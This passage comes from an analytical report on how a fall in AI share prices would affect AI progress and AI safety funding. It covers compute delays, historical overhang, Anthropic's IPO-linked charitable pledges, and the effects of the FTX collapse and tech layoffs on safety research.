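| 4 | 48.5 | 6.1 | 48.5 |

If the budget starts doubling again from $1 billion, compute grows 2.6-fold in the fourth year, as it did before the downturn. The developer remains a little over two years behind, because cheaper chips have made up about ten months of the three years. If investors instead restore the budget to its old path, compute grows 21-fold in a single year and the whole delay disappears, at least for compute.

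Most of that jump comes from the budget, which grows 16-fold in the fourth year, while chips improve by only about a third. During a ban, better chips pile up unused, but in a downturn developers can buy them as they come out, so their work already benefits from the improvement. The danger of a jump after a downturn therefore depends mainly on how suddenly investors return.

A 21-fold increase in one year is unlikely because, by Epoch's estimate, a data centre costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years to build. Developers would have the money before they had somewhere to install the chips. They could move faster if the downturn had left half-finished sites or idle chips they could buy. Algorithmic progress could also recover quickly once the chips were running. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, it adjusts to a change in compute within months to a few years, because the model does not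 account for teams that have broken up or researchers who have left the field.

### Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Heninger searched 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, which gave him several hundred graphs. To find a historical example of overhang, he looked for a technology that had progressed along a clear trend, paused for an outside reason such as a war or a law, and then progressed unusually fast until it rejoined the trend.

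The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped improving in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made little progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, drivers put them in cars and raised the record very rapidly for two years. The record still did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Few people had much money or any strategic reason to build faster cars, so the record is a weak guide to AI.

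In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested navies as another case, because treaties limited the major ones between the world wars and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. Heninger found a possible overhang in the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in any other great power's. The figures were too unreliable to settle the question, since some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought the size of a navy depended more on the threat of war than on technology.

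Heninger concluded that overhang, a jump in progress after a pause, is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or a slower one. His search is reasonable evidence that jumps don't normally follow pauses. But few important technologies have paused for outside reasons and then resumed, so he had little chance of finding a jump even if they were common after such pauses.

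He also suggested several reasons why jumps are rare, and they apply differently to a downturn. One is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. A downturn leaves no such restrictions, so developers could return to full speed as soon as they had the money.

His other reasons apply at least as well to a downturn as to a ban. A new technology depends on excitement about its future to attract investors and staff, and a long interruption destroys some of that excitement. Investors can return quickly, unlike students who have chosen other careers. A pause also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Racing cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers continued without them, but AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for some specialised chips.

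In a market downturn, chip makers would have less to spend on new designs, and some would cancel or postpone factories that take four or five years to build. If chips did not improve at all during the three frozen years in the example above, a developer whose budget then started doubling again from $1 billion would stay three full years behind. A developer whose budget returned to its old path would still be about ten months behind. Chips would probably keep improving, but more slowly than before, so the real delay would fall somewhere between the delay with no improvement and the delay with improvement at the old rate. For a year or two, bankrupt companies might also sell chips so cheaply that the remaining developers gained more from low prices than they lost from slower design.

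Heninger excluded pauses with a technical cause, but an AI winter could begin with one. Of the graphs he found, the one for optical fibre most resembled an overhang. Progress in optical fibre slowed because the next design needed three changes to work at once, then caught up rapidly when engineers achieved all three. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow periods and bursts as new designs replaced old ones. If AI entered a winter because current methods had stopped working, a better method could end it suddenly. Safety researchers might then face an unfamiliar kind of system with little warning.

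### Capability and share prices in 2026

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 gives a first, limited test of whether AI capabilities grow more slowly when share prices fall. The best single measure of capabilities is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains, so only differences between scores have meaning. The table shows selected record scores.

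| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Nvidia's shares reached a record close of $239.24 on 6 October. By 5 November they had fallen nearly 23% to $184.83, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 4.4% in that week's sell-off, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart and colleagues write that its score of 174 was above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

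From June to November the record rose by 11.5 points, about twice what a trend of 14 points a year would predict. Some of this rise could be due to a change in method, because Epoch now calculates the index with a different statistical model (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The last score in the table may therefore not be fully comparable with the others. Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds new models, and those scores can change by a few points. But neither change is a reason to think that progress slowed.

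Claude Fable 5.2 also ranked first, with a score of 65, on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models between 9 and 18 November, and that Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for the version before it. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *AI #197*, however, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessor.

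A fall in share prices does not slow AI within a few weeks, and there was no reason to expect it to. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, so the company had probably planned and paid for much of the model's training before Nvidia's shares peaked. Most models that developers start training after the fall will appear in 2027.

The index has lagged behind investment before. Investment in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, but the record score rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024. Measurement error could hide some progress, since Epoch's range for GPT-4 is about 121 to 130. Even so, the large gains came well after the investment, and a funding cut might take just as long to show in the index.

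So far, developers don't seem to have bought less compute either. On 5 November there were no reports of customers cancelling Nvidia orders. AMD's data-centre sales had more than doubled in its latest reporting period, and Intel's had grown by 78%, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026). These sales came before the worst of the sell-off, so they don't rule out later cuts. If progress slows in 2027, the cause will also be hard to identify, because Anthropic has chosen to delay its next model for safety reasons.

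### The delay for each year of downturn

The models above allow a rough estimate of how much a real loss of investment would delay AI progress, but the estimate depends on how much of that progress comes from compute. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year while algorithms improve 3.5-fold, compute accounts for about 54% of progress on a logarithmic scale and algorithms for 46%.

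The table applies these shares to a three-year downturn and assumes that leading developers' compute growth slows by the same proportion as the world's. In the first column of delays, algorithms improve as fast as before, even though researchers have less compute than they expected. In the second, all progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' rule.

| New computing capacity added each year | Delay per year if algorithms are unaffected | Delay per year if algorithms slow too |
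|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 3 months | 6 months |
| Falls to half of today's level | 4 to 5 months | 8 months |
| Falls to zero | 6 to 7 months | 12 months |

The last figure is too high. It implies that progress stops completely, but researchers could still run experiments on the chips they have. With β equal to 1, as in the earlier calculation, they would make about 40% of their usual algorithmic progress over the three years, and the delay would be just under ten months per year. The same effect would shorten the other delays in that column somewhat.

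Each year of a downturn would therefore plausibly delay AI progress by about three to ten months, before any catching up. Six months is a reasonable middle estimate for a winter in which companies keep adding chips but stop increasing how many they add. The low end is especially uncertain. It would be two or four months, rather than three, at the extremes of Whitfill and colleagues' interval for algorithmic progress.

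The range assumes that every leading developer has less money to spend for years. If a profitable company such as Google kept expanding, the most capable models would keep improving at close to that company's pace, and the delay could be near zero. It would also be near zero if share prices fell but spending on chips did not. AI agents that could improve algorithms without much more compute would shorten the delay. If a technical dead end caused the winter, the delay could be much longer, because more money would not solve the problem.

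How much of the delay would last depends on how spending recovers. If spending started growing again from its reduced level, most of the delay would remain. If investors quickly brought spending back to its old growth path, developers might recover much of the lost time within two or three years, the time it takes to build the largest data centres. In the break-even calculation, a safety field of constant size that loses half its output needs six months of lasting delay for every year of downturn to break even. Even a middling delay would therefore leave the field no better off once developers began to catch up.

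## Who pays for safety research, and how far that money depends on AI shares

Whether a downturn helps or harms safety research depends largely on how much of its funding the field keeps. A fall in AI shares would affect some funders within weeks and others hardly at all.

### How much money and how many people

Nobody publishes complete accounts for the field, so every total is an estimate. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. He listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many staff each had, which misses many academics and people whose employers do similar work under another name. A comparable estimate for 2022 was about 400, so if growth has continued, the field is now considerably larger than 1,100.

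Figures for spending are older and less complete. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is probably the largest donor. In an earlier funding survey, McAleese estimated from its published grants that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Its spending has probably risen since, because in 2025 it planned to give about $40 million through a single call for technical research proposals. It has given more than $8 billion in total since 2014, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, but that includes causes such as global health and animal welfare, so the total is a poor guide to its spending on safety.

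The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a small group of donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Tallinn reported about $51 million in grants for 2024, through this fund and other channels. Most of the money went to work on AI risk.

The UK AI Security Institute has described its budget as about £66 million a year, excluding the value of its access to public supercomputers. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither budget includes the access to models that developers give the institutes.

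These four amounts total roughly $200 million a year when converted to dollars. They are from different years, so the total only indicates scale. Anthropic alone plans to spend about as much each year on its testing partnership with Accenture.

No frontier developer publishes what it spends on its safety teams. An outsider can estimate the total by multiplying the number of researchers by the cost of each, but that cost depends heavily on how much compute they use and how one values their shares. For example, 300 researchers would cost $150 million a year at $500,000 each and $600 million at $2 million each. The developers together probably spend more on safety research than all the donors and governments listed here.

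| Funder | Yearly amount | Main effect of a fall in AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Unknown, probably hundreds of millions of dollars | Harder to raise money, though cash in hand is unaffected |
| Coefficient Giving | About $46 million (2023) | Its donors' technology shares lose value |
| Jaan Tallinn | About $51 million (2024) | His technology investments lose value, and cryptocurrency may fall too |
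| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Little until the next budget settlement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million (2024) | Little until Congress sets the next budget |

### How a fall in share prices reaches each funder

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed non-profit last year to avoid profiting from it personally, according to the Associated Press. The non-profit will still have less to give if Anthropic's shares fall. Much of the couple's other wealth has come from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which is spending heavily on AI and would probably suffer in the same downturn.

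Grants from this fortune have followed the market before. In 2022, when technology shares were falling, Coefficient Giving cut its planned grant to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to be available for such work in future. Those grants pay for global health, but the same donors support AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that month that the organisation might grow a lot. A fall in AI shares could therefore cancel an expansion that safety groups have begun to count on.

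From 2020 to 2024, Tallinn explicitly tied his giving to the volatile price of ether, a cryptocurrency. He promised to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price each year. That minimum was about $42 million for 2024, and he gave more. Using the year's lowest price kept the promise affordable, but if that price had halved, the guaranteed minimum would have halved too. He is also exposed to AI companies, having led an early investment round in Anthropic.

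The Future of Life Institute depends less on AI shares. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, and the institute sold most of it. A fall in AI shares does not reduce the value of cash, though inflation slowly does.

Public budgets react even more slowly. The British government sets spending plans for several years at a time, so a one-month fall in Nvidia's share price does not change what the British institute can spend. Congress sets the American institute's budget every year, which makes its funding less certain, but legislators do not base that budget on share prices. A long downturn could eventually reduce tax revenue or make AI seem less urgent, and either government might then spend less.

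A developer's safety budget depends more on its sales and cash. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It raised about $120 billion more by selling shares in November. But it has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, and must pay about half by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That half, about $450 billion, is roughly $200 billion more than the June cash and the November proceeds combined, and the difference has to come from sales or new financing.

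Many of Anthropic's cloud contracts require payment whether or not it uses the computing power. If sales fell, the company could save little on those contracts and would look to cut other spending, including staff and outside grants. Safety teams cost little, but that may not protect them if every department has to make cuts.

Lower share prices could also help safety groups outside the companies recruit. Developers pay researchers partly in shares, which a non-profit cannot match during a boom. If the shares lost half their value, some researchers would give up less by leaving, though the non-profit would still need money for their salaries.

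### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic's listing could change these proportions completely. In October the company announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. The prospectus lists the stake as 846,840,960 shares, slightly less than 5% of the company after the listing and worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83.

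The fund does not have to spend anything on safety research. It may give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Its first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions, so a safety group that campaigns for laws may have to find other funding.

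A rising share price would make the fund's existing shares worth more and could also bring it new ones. Each time Anthropic's value grows by 50%, the board may give the fund up to another 2% of the company. The first threshold is a share price of about $124.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by TechCrunch. At that price the fund's original shares would be worth $105 billion, and another 2% of the company would add about $45 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value, from $70 billion to $150 billion. On 3 December the shares were less than 4% below the threshold.

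Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offer price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* supports this estimate. It reports that the founders together held about 1.70 billion shares, including options, at the end of September. At $83 a share, 80% of those would be worth $113 billion, or $111 billion after subtracting the small number of shares the founders planned to sell in the offering.

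The pledges are not binding. Any founder may give later than expected, give less, or change the recipients, and the prospectus sets no minimum for safety research. The founders can sell or give away 98% of their shares without losing their say in company votes, so they could keep the pledges without giving up control. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

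The value of the founders' pledge has risen quickly. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder, which would have made 80% of their combined wealth about $21 billion. By November, the pledge was worth more than five times as much. The January estimate was already out of date because it ignored talks about a higher valuation. Still, nearly all of the increase came from investors being willing to pay more for shares, and it could disappear if they become willing to pay less.

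About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a programme in which the company matches their pledges of equity with non-voting shares. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that at $95 a share the employees' gifts could be worth about $23 billion and the match about $53 billion. Adding the fund's $80 billion at that price brings the total to $156 billion, excluding the founders' $112 billion.

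### What halving the share price would do

The table shows all four sources at three prices. Employees have pledged about 242 million shares, a figure calculated from TechCrunch's estimate. The fund receives no extra shares at any of these prices.

| Source | At $120 (3 December) | At $83 (offer price) | At $41.50 (half the offer price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $162 billion | $112 billion | $56 billion |
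| Public Benefit Fund | $102 billion | $70 billion | $35 billion |
| Company match | $66 billion | $46 billion | $23 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $29 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $359 billion | $248 billion | $124 billion |

The founders, employees and company promised shares rather than fixed sums, so if the share price halves, charities receive half as much money. If they had promised dollars, they would have to give up twice as many shares, but charities would receive the same amount as long as the donors could still pay.

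Even $124 billion is about 600 times the roughly $200 million that donors and governments have been spending on safety research each year, but nobody knows how much of it will go to safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety and to organisations associated with effective altruism, which also support work on poverty and animal welfare. The Associated Press found poverty and animal welfare charities preparing for gifts, and the US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon give to a savings programme for American children.

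Suppose the donors spend the whole sum evenly over ten years and the share price never changes again.

| Proportion spent on safety research | Yearly amount at $83 | Yearly amount at $41.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $248 million | $124 million |
| 5% | $1.24 billion | $620 million |
| 10% | $2.48 billion | $1.24 billion |

In this example, the percentage that donors spend on safety matters more than whether the share price halves. If they spent 10% on safety after a crash, the field would receive five times as much as if they spent 1% with no crash. The low case would still add considerably to what safety groups outside companies receive now.

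A fall in Anthropic's shares therefore mainly threatens growth that has not happened yet. A group that waits for the money before hiring would lose little of what it already has, but a group that doubles its staff because it expects gifts in 2027 would still have salaries to pay if the gifts were halved or went to another cause. Lost growth matters for the field as a whole because, in the earlier calculation, a downturn does more harm when it stops a field from growing.

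### When the shares can be sold or given

Most of the promised shares cannot reach charities yet. When a company goes public, existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period when they may not sell their shares. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule from the prospectus as it stood before the company enlarged the offering, so some amounts have changed slightly.

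| Date | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees and some others may sell up to about 316 million shares |
| 15 December 2026 to early February 2027 | About 1.3 billion more shares become available in four stages |
| After the annual results, early in 2027 | Up to 1.7 billion more, then further stages |
| 17 May 2027, or earlier if first-quarter results are out | Up to 3 billion more, and founders may transfer up to 29% of their holdings |
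| 18 November 2027, or earlier if third-quarter results are out | Founders may transfer the rest |

At the offer price, 29% of the founders' holdings is worth about $40 billion, so they could make very large gifts next summer. They could not give the full 80% until the later date. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, according to the Associated Press.

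Employees have few ways to protect a planned gift from a fall in the share price. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days after making the plan before their first sale.

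The sales themselves may lower the price. Holders become free to sell about 1.6 billion shares over the first 76 days, more than the public bought in the offering. Fear of such selling helped push the shares down as much as 10% before trading opened on 20 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The founders have also pledged more shares than were in the offering, so they could not sell them all quickly without driving down the price.

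A gift of shares may still take years to reach a research group. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that take irrevocable gifts. The donor usually gets a tax deduction at once and can recommend grants later, and American law sets no general deadline for making those grants. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending charitable money well is hard and does not happen automatically.

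But a donor-advised fund can protect the money before anyone decides how to use it. The fund can usually sell donated shares without paying capital gains tax and put the proceeds into cash or other investments. If an employee transferred $1 million in shares next spring and the fund sold them at once, a crash that summer would not reduce the eventual grants. If the fund kept the shares, the employee could not take the donation back, but its value would still depend on Anthropic's share price.

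### Reserves, longer grants and steadier spending

Research groups can protect themselves with reserves. A group that spends $2 million a year and loses half its income for three years needs $3 million, or 18 months' spending, to continue unchanged. If the loss lasts four years, it needs $4 million, or two years' spending. Donors may dislike giving a charity that much money to keep in a bank, especially when other groups could use it to hire people. A smaller reserve can still give a group time to finish experiments and find new donors before it lays anyone off.

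A grant for several years offers much of the same protection if the donor sets the money aside at the start. The researchers then know they have salaries until a certain date, and any fall in the value of the donor's shares affects later applicants first. A promise to pay each year from the donor's current wealth offers less protection. Having several donors also helps, as effective altruists learned from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. But donors who all hold Anthropic shares could withdraw at the same time.

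A large fund can spread a loss over several years by basing its spending on an average of past values, as many university endowments do. Suppose a fund worth $70 billion spends 5% a year, or $3.5 billion, and then its value halves. If it spends 5% of its current value, its grants fall at once to $1.75 billion. If it spends 5% of its average value over three years, they fall to about $2.9 billion in the first year, $2.3 billion in the second and $1.75 billion in the third. Averaging uses up more of the fund's capital but gives grantees time to adjust.

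Diversification reduces the loss. If AI shares fall by 50% and other shares by 20%, a donor who holds only AI shares loses half, while one who divides the money equally between the two loses 35%. Selling some AI shares for cash would protect a donor more, because a crash in AI would probably also lower the prices of other technology shares and cryptocurrency. But a donor who sells early gives up any later gains. Donors who had sold Anthropic shares at January's valuation would have missed most of the money they can now give away.

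### Holding AI shares on purpose

Some donors deliberately keep AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. The shares should rise if AI advances quickly, giving the donor more to spend when the danger is greatest. If progress is slow, the donor has less money but more time. A supporter of the strategy argued in 2024 that if AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market's value to 50%, their shares could do about ten times as well as the market, leaving donors who had sold comparatively poor.

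A small example shows when this makes sense. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares multiply a donor's money by 2.5 if progress is fast and by 0.5 if it is slow, while a mixed portfolio multiplies it by 1.5 either way. Both have the same average return. If a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, the expected good from each dollar invested is:

AI shares: 0.5 × 3 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 4

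Mixed portfolio: 0.5 × 3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 1.5 = 3

If a dollar instead does three times as much good when progress is slow, AI shares yield 2 and the mixed portfolio still yields 3. With these returns, the donor should hold AI shares only if money is more useful when AI is booming.

Whether a safety donor should hold AI shares depends partly on what other donors hold. In a boom, Anthropic's founders and employees could give far more than safety groups can readily spend, so an extra dollar would achieve little. In a crash, many donors would cut back together, and the same dollar might help keep an experienced team from breaking up. The field already has a very large stake in AI shares through Anthropic, so a donor who holds cash or government bonds could keep giving when others cut back.

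Mission hedging also fails if share prices fall while AI keeps improving. This happened on a small scale in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell but the best score on Epoch's index rose. A successful hedge is useful only if donors sell the shares and researchers spend the money before dangerous systems arrive.

Critics object that the strategy gives AI safety funders a reason to want AI companies to succeed. They compare it to a climate campaigner investing in oil. Supporters reply that a donor can hold the shares in a charitable account and never profit personally. This only partly answers the objection, since donors who look forward to giving away billions may still hesitate to support a law that would lower the share price.

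Some people who are very pessimistic about AI would choose investments that gain when AI shares fall, because they think safety research has a good chance of success only if progress slows. They would then have money to donate during a downturn, when laid-off researchers and cheap chips might both be available. The drawback is that bets against AI shares lose money for as long as the boom continues.

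## What recent funding losses did to research groups and careers

AI safety research lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within days. Around the same time, large technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people, including several teams that worked on AI ethics. These are the closest recent examples of what happens to people in the field when a donor or employer cuts spending, though neither was an AI winter, since investment in AI was about to rise steeply. The best evidence on whether people who leave research come back is from other sciences, where economists have followed thousands of careers for years.

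### The Future Fund and its grants

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in late February 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reports that within about four months the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million in total. At that pace, the fund would have spent about $60 million a year on AI, more than the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, spent on AI safety in 2023. At $150,000 per researcher per year, $60 million would pay for 400 people. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the entire field at that size two months before FTX collapsed.

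Some of the money went to established projects. Ought, a non-profit, received $5 million for a research assistant built on language models, and a mathematics professor at Cornell received $1.5 million for work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. But the fund also made many small grants to newcomers. It gave more than 100 people budgets to distribute and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research and study, mostly in AI safety, and more than 30 grants paid for people to train or change careers. A grant of up to $490,000 supported a nine-week summer course in machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students.

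The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees still waiting for payments did not receive them. One, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to leave his course, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS (2023).

People who had already been paid faced a different problem, because the lawyers winding up FTX could sue to recover the money. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, decided to return $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers. Others had to decide whether to spend a grant they might later have to repay. The deadline for most claims did not pass until November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. For two years, a group with money in the bank could not safely treat all of it as a reserve.

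FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which summarises a New York Times report. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which kept the cash when the bankruptcy estate sold the shares to other investors in 2024. The losses therefore fell on charities, academics and students rather than on Anthropic.

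### How other donors responded

Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and growing the effective altruism movement, but honoured existing commitments and kept considering urgent requests. The pause ended after about seven weeks, but the standard for new grants was higher. To set it, staff ranked nearly every grant they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some by funders connected to FTX, and asked which they would make again. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past spending would clearly have qualified, and another 30% under certain conditions (Karnofsky 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*).

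Karnofsky nonetheless expected total spending in these areas to stay level or rise. More groups were competing for Open Philanthropy's money, partly because FTX's funding was gone and partly because the field had grown. Open Philanthropy's main donors also had less to give because Meta's shares fell in 2022. A group could therefore lose its funding even if the largest donor was spending as much as before.

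Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund grants or wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It spent $753,162 on career transitions for individual applicants and supported some of the affected organisations separately. A similar fund's average grant was $34,600, and at that rate the $753,162 would cover about 22 people.

That similar fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, specialises in small grants for new projects. It made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. A former manager recalls in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the collapse brought it more applications and harder decisions. Managers mostly worked part-time and were already struggling to keep up. The fund then put about 40% of the grants that met its standard on hold because it was unsure of its income, according to *Long-Term Future Fund April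 2023 grant recommendations*. One person who had applied in April wrote there that the fund had not answered two emails over four months.

In 2023, EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, tried to raise about $2.7 million for its next six months, and it later reported that the worst of the shortage was over. The amount was tiny compared with what AI companies were raising that year, but people applying for a first grant still had to wait while a few managers worked out what they could afford.

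### Whether ChatGPT hides the effect

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. Public interest in AI risk rose sharply, governments began setting up safety institutes, and AI companies hired. Any measure of the field's size in 2023 therefore reflects both the loss of charitable money and the surge in interest and public money.

The counts suggest that the surge was larger. McAleese's estimate of the whole field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, or grew about 40% a year. His estimate of technical researchers rose from about 300 to 600, although the later estimate includes organisations that the earlier one missed. A curve he had fitted before the collapse predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025.

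These estimates cannot show what happened in between. For the later one, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had as many staff as it had in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*). A group that laid off half its staff in 2023 and rehired by 2025 would therefore appear unchanged. A group that closed in 2023 may be missing altogether, since organisations that still have websites and staff are easier to find. A figure for 2024 also circulated, but it was extrapolated from 2022 at 28% a year, according to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

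The dates when groups began are more informative. Excluding a duplicated entry, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 14 technical groups founded in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. For policy and other non-technical groups, the numbers are 4, 7 and 11. One might expect a dip only in technical groups if the collapse discouraged people from starting small research organisations while public interest encouraged policy work, but a difference of four groups could easily be chance. The largest technical group founded in 2023 was the government-funded UK AI Security Institute, which had about 50 technical staff by 2025.

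AI Watch, a website that records who works where in AI safety, lists 931 positions that began in 2021, 717 in 2022 and 534 in 2023, though one person can hold several. The most likely explanation for the decline is that volunteers had not yet entered the recent data. Recorded departures also fell by a third in 2023, and the site's compilers warn that too many dates are missing for the yearly figures to be useful yet.

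To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare people who lost Future Fund grants with similar people funded by other sources. Both groups were exposed to the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT, so a difference between them would be better evidence of the effect of losing a grant. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI safety. The collapse clearly interrupted some careers, but it did not stop the field from growing. An AI winter would bring no similar surge of interest to offset the lost funding, and a fall in interest might make the loss worse.

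### The layoffs at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

People usually cite the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 as evidence that companies cut ethics and safety teams first. In each of the three best-known cases, a company closed or broke up an entire team.

| Company | Company-wide cut | Ethics or responsible-AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About 50% | Dismissed all but one member of its machine-learning ethics team |
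| Microsoft, early 2023 | Just under 5% | Dismissed the last seven or so members of its ethics and society team |
| Meta, 2022–2023 | 13% in November 2022, then another 10,000 jobs | Closed its responsible innovation team in September 2022 and split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 |

A fair test would compare these losses with those among everyone who did similar work at the same company. Twitter's ethics team fared much worse than the company as a whole, but the larger trust and safety department, which dealt with abuse and harmful posts, fared better. Yoel Roth, who ran the department, said the November layoffs had affected about 15% of its staff. According to figures later obtained by Australia's online safety regulator, by May 2023 Twitter had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% and the engineers who worked on safety by 80%, from 279 to 55. Elon Musk, the new owner, said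 the whole company had been cut by roughly 80%.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, according to the newsletter Platformer. The company moved most of them to other teams in October 2022 and dismissed the remaining seven in March 2023. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI. Measured against that total, the dismissals were a 2% cut, smaller than the company's overall cut. But this percentage understates the cut, because the total is Microsoft's own count and only just over a third of those people worked on responsible AI full-time. The team had also helped designers apply the company's principles to products, which a central policy office could not simply take over.

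Meta closed its responsible innovation team of roughly two dozen people two months before its first mass layoff. When it split up its Responsible AI team in 2023, it moved most of the members to generative AI products. They could continue similar work there, but under managers responsible for releasing the products.

The figures don't support the claim that companies always cut safety work first. Small central teams with no product of their own were easy to close, but companies kept or reassigned much of the work done elsewhere. The examples also exaggerate the pattern, because journalists report when an ethics team closes but rarely when one survives. If a company closes ten of its 200 teams at random, each team has a 5% chance of closing. Across dozens of such companies, some ethics teams would close even if no manager had anything against them.

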